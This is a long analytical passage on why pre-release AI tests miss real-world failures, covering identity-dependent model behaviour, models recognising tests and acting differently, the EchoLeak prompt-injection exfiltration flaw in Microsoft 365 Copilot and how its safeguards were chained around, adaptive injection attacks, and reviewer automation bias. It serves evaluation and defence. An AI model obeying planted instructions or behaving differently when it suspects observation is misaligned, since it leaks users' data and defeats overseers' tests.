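Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios could cost $25,000 to $75,000 with a leading model on complex tasks. In the experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the average number of runs from 100 to 22. But the pass rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, so the gate had no real decline to detect, and trials with deliberately introduced faults are still to come. For now, the case for the rule rests mainly on standard statistics, which assume that runs are independent. A provider can undermine that assumption by reusing stored answers to identical inputs or updating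 the model halfway through a test. Sending inconclusive cases to a person helps only if that person can spot faults the gate missed.

### The same tasks with a different user

These calculations also treat the tests as a random sample of the situations the system will face in use. A test can represent the task accurately but misrepresent something else, such as the user.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this for Transluce in August 2026. They worked mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can include the user's email address in the text the model reads. They prepared 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. Claude predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard exam questions, graded answers and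 responded to borderline harmful requests. Each task used the same set of about 100 items for every identity, and no task had anything to do with who the user was.

The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general public. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The invented employees had a weaker effect in the same direction, while celebrities from outside AI had almost no effect on Claude's confidence in its own behaviour, so both the name and the employer seem to matter.

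Some individual names had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the same measure of confidence fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For another well-known name, suspicion rose by 14 points. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment and think the behaviour is an accident of training. When they tried Askell's name on 24 models from several companies, the confidence measure fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

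This is harder to notice in newer models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of trouble. Older models often mentioned the user in that reasoning, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing so in 30 percent of cases and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in 64 percent. The latest Claude and GPT models do so in under 3 percent of cases, but their answers still shift. A developer who reads the reasoning will usually find nothing, and has to run the same task under many names and compare the averages.

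In the main experiment, the researchers could read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions. But most of the effect on confidence remained when they switched the reasoning off, so the written reasoning was probably not the main cause.

Selection affects this study as well. The researchers expanded the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that hadn't, including one where the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. The dropped tasks tended to have clear-cut answers. The study mostly measures predictions, grades and attitudes, so it does not show that models do worse work for some users. It does show that a test full of invented names and companies can miss behaviour that depends on real ones.

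This study and the Google exam both tested models that were already available, so neither determined whether a model was released. Only the developers could change or withdraw the models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also pick up signs that it has no real user. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, the classifier correctly identified which was the test more than 70 percent of the time for every model. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

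When a model recognises a test, its score can be misleadingly high or low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control simulated robots, includes some evidence that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. But the two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, but decided that the test probably called for it to pour, and did so.

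Experiments that manipulate a model's awareness of being tested also have mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one team that added or removed models' thoughts about being tested and found that this changed how often they acted covertly. Another team found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Awareness of being tested can therefore distort a test score, but nobody can yet correct the score for it.

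### What sampling real use can repair

One remedy is to test models on real conversations. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking".

OpenAI's simulation method, which replays recent ChatGPT conversations with a new model, comes close to this. A random sample contains real users' topics, names and spelling mistakes in roughly their real proportions, so a failure rate measured on it is informative about everyday use. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones (5.1 percent and 5.4 percent), compared with almost 100 percent of traditional tests.

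Random sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent, the figure the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. Developers therefore have to search for rare and severe faults deliberately, using difficult questions that are poorly suited to estimating everyday rates.

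The sample can also differ from real use. OpenAI's sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. The replay can also be unrealistic, especially when the model uses tools. The method forecast that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as web searches 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and live environments.

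Outside auditors rarely have private conversations to sample. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts from public data were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The public-data forecasts are less accurate but still useful to an auditor without access to the company's records.

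Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, has a more basic objection to sampling random interactions for people to evaluate. He told Krywko that it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". He is right about sampling from a model that is already in use, because the harm may have happened by the time anyone reads the conversation. Replaying old conversations before release partly answers his objection, because it can expose new faults in a new model in familiar situations. But it can't help when the situation is new. If the vendor gives the hospital's assistant the power to book appointments, last year's messages contain no bookings, so somebody has to imagine the possible failures and write tests for them.

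## The 2025 data leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Test authors also have to imagine what a hostile outsider might do. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a way to steal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. An attacker only had to email an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, confidential information could leave the company without the employee clicking on anything.

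The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It arose from how Microsoft had connected a language model to mail, files and a display, so nobody could have found it by testing the model alone.

### How Copilot connected mail to private files

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, describe the parts of the product involved. In simplified form, they work like this:

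1. Mail arrives in the employee's inbox. Anyone who knows the address can send it.
2. The employee asks Copilot a question, such as a request to summarise recent emails.
3. Copilot retrieves emails and files that seem relevant. It can read whatever the employee is allowed to open.
4. The model receives the question and the retrieved text together and writes an answer.
5. Outlook, Teams or a browser displays the answer, including any links and images. To show an image stored elsewhere, the program contacts another computer, and that request can carry information with it.

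Each part is useful, and retrieval is the main reason to buy the product, since a model can't answer questions about a company's projects without the company's documents. But retrieval also placed an outsider's email beside private files in the model's input. The model followed instructions in the email as if the employee had written them, and displaying its response allowed the data to leave the company.

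Microsoft had anticipated such attacks. A classifier screened incoming text for hidden instructions, a filter removed certain outside links from answers, and a browser policy limited the sources from which the display could load content. The researchers found a gap in each safeguard and combined the gaps. OpenAI had a similar problem with its April 2025 update, because each change had looked good when engineers tested it separately.

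The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) had already recorded a flaw that let attackers steal data from Copilot by planting instructions. Microsoft patched that flaw but did not disclose the details of the fix.

### Severity, repair and harm

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the company's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Aim published its findings on June 11.

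Gruss put the delay at five months, which he called "on the (very) high side". He attributed it partly to the novelty of the problem, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. The repair was easy for customers because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could fix it for everyone at once.

Published severity scores for the flaw differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, from a vulnerability tracking service, lists 7.5 (high). The lower score is still based on an attack that is simple to carry out and requires no account and no action by the victim. It reflects a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability.

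Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence that anyone had been targeted. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Microsoft runs the service and a victim would have noticed little. But Aim sells AI security and had a strong reason to mention any victim it knew of, so its agreement with Microsoft is fairly good evidence that no one was harmed.

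Customers could have reduced their exposure by restricting which files Copilot was allowed to use. Only Microsoft could repair the flaw.

### Why a model obeys an email

EchoLeak relied on prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden instruction.

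Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give some passages less authority, but they cannot guarantee that it will do so. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

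However, following a stray instruction is often harmless. Microsoft (2025) counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaking data or taking an action the user did not intend. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a channel for sending data out. He had already seen simpler versions of the attack in a dozen products.

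In the hospital example, the assistant reads patients' messages, so it is exposed to outside text. If it can open only the record of the patient who wrote the message, and the reply goes only to that patient, there is little to steal. Suppose the vendor then lets it search all records for similar cases. The model and its test scores would stay the same, but a patient could now write a message that gets the assistant to include details from another patient's record in its draft reply. Unless the nurse noticed, those details would go to the patient who wrote the message.

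### Attack surfaces that deployment adds

A deployed system's attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can influence it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that every component added to an AI agent widens its attack surface. The guidance recommends most of the measures in the right-hand column below.

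| Added at deployment | What a test before release can cover | What needs security review, access design or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Whether the assistant obeys instructions planted in sample emails, files and web pages | Limits on which sources can appear beside private data; logs of what the assistant retrieves |
| Tools | Whether planted text can trigger a wrong action in a closed test environment | Minimal permissions for each tool; human approval for costly or irreversible actions |
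| Memory | Whether text from one session distorts answers in a later one | Records of where each memory came from; monitoring over weeks of use |
| Third-party extensions | The versions available on the day of the test | Vetting of suppliers; a list of approved versions; new checks when one changes |
| Accounts | Whether users in sample roles can reach data they should not | The customer's real permissions; stolen credentials; access that grows over time |
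| Later updates | The new version, if the vendor runs the gate again | Notice of changes made by other companies; a way to restore the old version |

An AI assistant's memory is hard to test because something stored in it may affect an answer much later. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog post to have an assistant summarise it, which plants a preference for one cloud supplier in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and it strongly recommends that one. Testers can reproduce this sequence if they think of it, but they can't cover every page that users might visit over several weeks.

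The vendor has little control over accounts, because each customer decides who may see what. The joint guidance describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and payments, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker who then compromises a minor tool the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. A test at launch could have found that the agent's permissions were too broad, but the tool had not yet been compromised.

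Even a product designed for security leaves much of this work to the organisation that installs it. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) presents a hardened version of a personal AI assistant that passes all 356 of its automated tests, 95 of which simulate attacks. The paper states that this is not a certification. The installing organisation remains responsible for its hardware and facilities, and for getting a qualified assessor to approve the result.

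### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound on a failure rate assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. That assumption is weaker for security tests than for most others, because an attacker looks for inputs that the tests left out and may need only one success.

Many tests of prompt injection use a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. A defence can score well on such a test because it recognises the listed attacks, or because the model already resists them without its help. When *AutoDojo* (2026) ran a fixed set against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, only 0.3 percent of the attacks succeeded, so any defence tested on that model would have looked almost perfect. *AutoDojo* generates new attacks, and these succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed set.

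An adaptive attacker observes how the system responds and revises the next attempt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of 12 published defences withstood strong adaptive attacks.

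The result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model tested in November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66 percent at the largest budget. A reported resistance rate therefore means little without the attacker's budget.

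Some defences work much better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract planted secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code inspected each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

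This was probably an easier problem than Microsoft's, since the researchers knew which secrets they had planted. Copilot is meant to show employees confidential information, so a filter cannot block all of it. But the experiment supports a general preference for protections that do not depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its classifier for hidden instructions is probabilistic, while a rule that stops the display from loading any outside image would be deterministic, at least for that channel.

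### Testing with the safeguards on and off

A vendor that tests only the finished product won't know how much of the product's safety depends on each safeguard. In a hypothetical example, one assistant's model follows 20 percent of planted instructions, but a filter catches 95 percent of those cases, so 1 percent of attacks succeed. A second assistant has no filter, and its model follows 1 percent of planted instructions. Both get the same score on a test of the whole product. But if an attacker finds wording that the filter always misses, the success rate against the first assistant rises to 20 percent, while the rate against the second stays at 1 percent.

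Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that AI companies should report the results of dangerous-capability tests run both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what a model could do if somebody removed or bypassed them, and tests with safeguards show whether they work. A model may seem safe only because it isn't yet capable of much harm, so its good score may be little evidence of how well the same safeguards would work on a stronger successor.

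Models with similar dangerous knowledge can differ in how often they comply with dangerous requests. In a 2025 comparison by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 percent on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking exam questions to estimate what each model knew. Outsiders can do this without the company's help, but it is a rough substitute for testing the model without safeguards.

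Which test matters more depends on how the developer releases the model. If people can use it only through the developer's servers, the safeguards stay in place unless someone gets around them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so the results without safeguards are more realistic.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the harm from misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success causes. The formula subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, then multiplies the remainder by a factor for the release conditions. This factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for access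 limited to trusted customers, and potentially higher for published weights.

Suppose a model adds $10 million a year in expected harm when it is open to the public on the developer's servers. Limiting it to vetted customers might multiply that harm by 0.2, to $2 million, while publishing the weights might multiply it by 3, to $30 million. The model's capability scores would be identical in all three cases, so the developer can't determine how much risk a release carries with a gate based only on those scores.

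The dollar amounts and factors in this example are invented. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative too, and say that evidence on the effect of release conditions is the weakest part of the model. The formula is still useful because a company must state what it assumes about access in order to use it. Release conditions also determine whether a company can correct a mistake. Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

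### Copilot and official advice in 2026

Similar flaws have continued to appear in Microsoft's assistants. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed one in Copilot's enterprise search, described in its *SearchLeak* (2026). The flaw combined prompt injection with two familiar types of web security bug, and could have let an attacker obtain emails, meeting details and files after the victim clicked a single link. Microsoft rated it critical, although it scored 6.5, or medium, on the standard scale, partly because the victim had to click. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft fixed it on its servers and reported no evidence of misuse, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

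Varonis had already reported a one-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot in August 2025, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. According to United Nations University, Varonis later found another leak in the consumer version, with a severity score of 8.8. Microsoft says it responds to reports by fixing the specific flaw and looking for variants. The repeated discoveries suggest that variants are hard to find when a product has so many parts. They don't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, since researchers may examine a widely used product more closely.

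Microsoft has also added protection outside Copilot. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) describes a new feature of the company's email security service that targets malicious instructions in mail. Checking mail makes sense because search indexes the text of an email, including hidden text, and makes it available to Copilot. But this feature also depends on recognising attacks, and David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

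The joint guidance from May 2026 advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. It also finds that current security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". An assistant that searches all of an employee's mail and files fits poorly with the advice to limit access, but customers buy it to read private files.

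### Putting the attack inside the gate

A vendor could reply that these are reasons to build a better pre-release test. It could attack the complete product before release, a practice known as red-teaming. To do this, it could build a test company with invented emails and files, plant marked secrets in them, and connect the real retrieval system, filters and display. An attacking program would then try to extract the secrets, revising its approach after each failure. The vendor would block the launch if a marked secret reached an outside computer.

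This reply is largely convincing. *AutoDojo* and the agent swarms show that a program can now generate new attacks, so the vendor can repeat the test with every update. The test would also cover the connections between parts, where EchoLeak arose. Aim's researchers found the flaw from outside Microsoft in about three months. Microsoft's own staff, who knew how the product worked, might well have found it sooner if they had attacked the whole system as persistently.

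But choosing a pass mark is difficult. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model. A rule that no attack may ever succeed would therefore have blocked all 13, while tolerating a few successes leaves openings for attackers, who can keep trying with little effort.

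A more workable rule is to assume that some injections will succeed and to require that they can't do much damage. David C cites the principle that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. In the hospital, the assistant would lose access to all other patients' records whenever it read a patient's message. A reviewer can check the design for this limit, and a test can confirm that the program enforces it, whatever the model outputs.

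Applying the principle strictly would make Copilot less capable, because it couldn't use internal files to help an employee answer a customer's email. Microsoft relies on the user's consent for some actions instead. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the employee has to approve and send it.

Red-teaming before release also does not test what the customer adds later, and its results go out of date as attackers get better models, so the vendor and the hospital still have to monitor the system in use. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls in the logs may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

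## Experiments on people who check AI output

Many safeguards depend on a person's attention. For example, someone has to read the logs to notice a series of failed tool calls. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) studied tools that let AI agents repair and change software. They found that the tools' safety depends mainly on outside controls such as human approval, and that little research covers how developers interpret or override the agents' decisions.

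In one common arrangement, human reviewers see only what the automated gate has flagged, so they cannot catch what it misses. Yet human review is a common answer to worries about an imperfect gate.

### A reviewer behind a gate

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The gate flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 2 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones. A human reviewer then sees 2,088 flags, of which 4.3 percent are correct.

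| Arrangement | Outputs a person reads | Harmful outputs that pass | Sound outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks every flag | 0 | 10 | 1,998 |
| A reviewer decides on each flag and wrongly clears a fifth of the real ones | 2,088 | 28 | None, if the reviewer recognises every false alarm |
| The gate blocks every flag, and a reviewer reads everything else and misses a fifth of the harmful outputs | 97,912 | 2 | 1,998, if the reviewer raises no false alarms |

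In the second arrangement, the 10 harmful outputs that the gate missed still pass, and the reviewer lets through another 18. The reviewer also releases up to 1,998 sound outputs, or 111 for each harmful one let through. That may be worthwhile for a bank whose gate freezes customers' payments, but it isn't for the hospital, where blocking a draft only means that the nurse writes the reply herself.

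The third arrangement is much safer, but reading the outputs at one a minute would take more than 1,600 hours. A company might instead have the reviewer sample 1 percent of the passed outputs. That sample of 979 would contain 0.1 harmful outputs on average, so about nine in ten such samples would contain none. A clean sample would be weak evidence that the gate works, because more than a third of samples that size would be clean even without the gate.

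Checking unflagged cases is more useful when faults are common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the American food aid programme, where errors are far more frequent than in this example. When the AI's detection rate fell from 100 to 60 percent, the number of jurisdictions meeting their target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed.

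### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The reviewer's one-in-five error rate is an assumption. The real rate depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

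In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of wrong advice on 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

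| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong.

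These percentages do not apply directly to clinics. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The comparison probably also exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

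The overall loss of accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. If the very experienced radiologists kept the same two accuracy rates, they would be right 71 percent of the time with a system that erred in 30 percent of cases, and 82 percent of the time with one that erred in 2 percent. But almost all of the remaining loss would fall on the cases the system got wrong, where the hospital most needed a second opinion.

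People defer to other people much as they defer to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Physicians given wrong answers by ChatGPT

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested advice from a real language model. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

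Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70 percent of participants had chosen to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The scores cover all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three flawed ones, scores on those fell by about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so some of that fall may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Training did not prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it, because all the physicians were trained.

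Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In an earlier trial described by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from the model. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

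### Where human review has worked

Much larger trials show that people and AI can work well together. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two people. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. MASAI did not test AI without human readers, so it did not measure how much the people added. But it suggests that automation bias need not cancel out the benefits of a good system in real use.

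Experience also protects some reviewers from being misled by AI errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its written explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21 percent, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

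*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine people reading brain scans. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 percent to 23 percent. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent.

Sánchez suggests that studies differ partly because some AI output is easier to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image at once, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the hospital's nurse should be better at spotting a drug that conflicts with the patient's medication list than at noticing that a draft leaves out a warning sign.

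### Rare faults

In these experiments, wrong advice was common. In real use it may be rare, and people miss a larger share of the things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this effect, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

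*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, searchers can distinguish them from their surroundings about as well as when they are common, but require more evidence before reporting one. As a result, they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. They may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show similar patterns to novices.

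In the example of 100,000 outputs, the gate makes the reviewer's task easier by raising the share of harmful outputs the reviewer sees from 0.1 percent to 4.3 percent, but that share is still low. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of the harmful outputs the gate flagged instead of 20 percent, 37 harmful outputs would pass instead of 28. Reading drafts differs from searching images, so the exact rates may not apply. If the same effect occurs, improving a model could make its reviewers less reliable, because they would have fewer faults to find.

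### Twice as much code to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to use AI to double engineers' output within 12 months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

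Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The company's total volume tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

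The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost human reviews had added little, or the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals also depend on somebody noticing a fault, and people were examining less of the code. The results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out slower damage.

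The company measured success by accepted pull requests, which did not show that human review had declined. Outside researchers found the decline in the company's records, but only the company could change its review rules. Other companies may see different results, because conditions for AI coding at this one were unusually favourable, with no limits on AI budgets.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes similar pressure on developers elsewhere, who reported that the volume of AI-assisted work can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

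*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after the researchers reweighted the data by contributor, which suggests that it partly reflects who uses AI most heavily, rather than reviewers treating AI-written code differently.

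### When two checks miss the same fault

If a gate and a reviewer both examine every output, a harmful one passes only when both miss it. Suppose the gate misses 10 percent of harmful outputs and the reviewer misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, and 2 percent of harmful outputs pass. But if the reviewer misses everything the gate misses, 10 percent pass, the same as with the gate alone. The combined miss rate therefore depends on the reviewer's miss rate for harmful outputs that the gate missed, which may be much higher than the reviewer's overall miss rate.

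An eye-tracking study in British breast screening measured how AI affects readers' detection of cancer. Ten readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. They looked less often and for less time at cases where the AI had wrongly given no prompt, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

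If an AI system missed 10 percent of cancers, then at those detection rates the AI and the reader would both miss 2.9 percent of cancers when the reader worked without the AI's prompts, and 6.1 percent when the reader saw them. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study was small and its cases included an unusually high number of AI errors.

Errors also coincide when both checks lack the same information. After the hospital's vendor cut how much of each record the assistant read, a nurse who saw only the shortened record would also miss the danger of ibuprofen, but a pharmacist with the full medication list could catch it. A second AI model has a related weakness as a reviewer, because models from different companies tended to fail the same questions in Google's exam.

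An independent check must also be able to influence the outcome. OpenAI's testers noticed something that its automated tests had missed, but the company overruled them. But when a person makes the final decision, their mistakes take effect too, as when a Waymo remote assistant gave a robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus.

### Making reviewers more reliable

Airports plant test cases to keep screeners alert. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, software adds images of weapons or bombs to X-rays of real bags. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback and a score. In the United States, those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

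Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted cases on students searching for the letter T among Ls. The real task had 250 trials, 10 percent of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts with feedback helped students find more of the real ones without a significant rise in false alarms. But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each one. If a hospital plants only dangerous drug suggestions in AI output, its nurses may get no better at noticing missed symptoms.

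Becker and colleagues list simpler remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Evidence on whether adding a second human reader helps is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory study in which pairs missed fewer rare targets than individuals did, and another in which people missed fewer when each searched for a different type of target. But an earlier experiment found no benefit from working in pairs.

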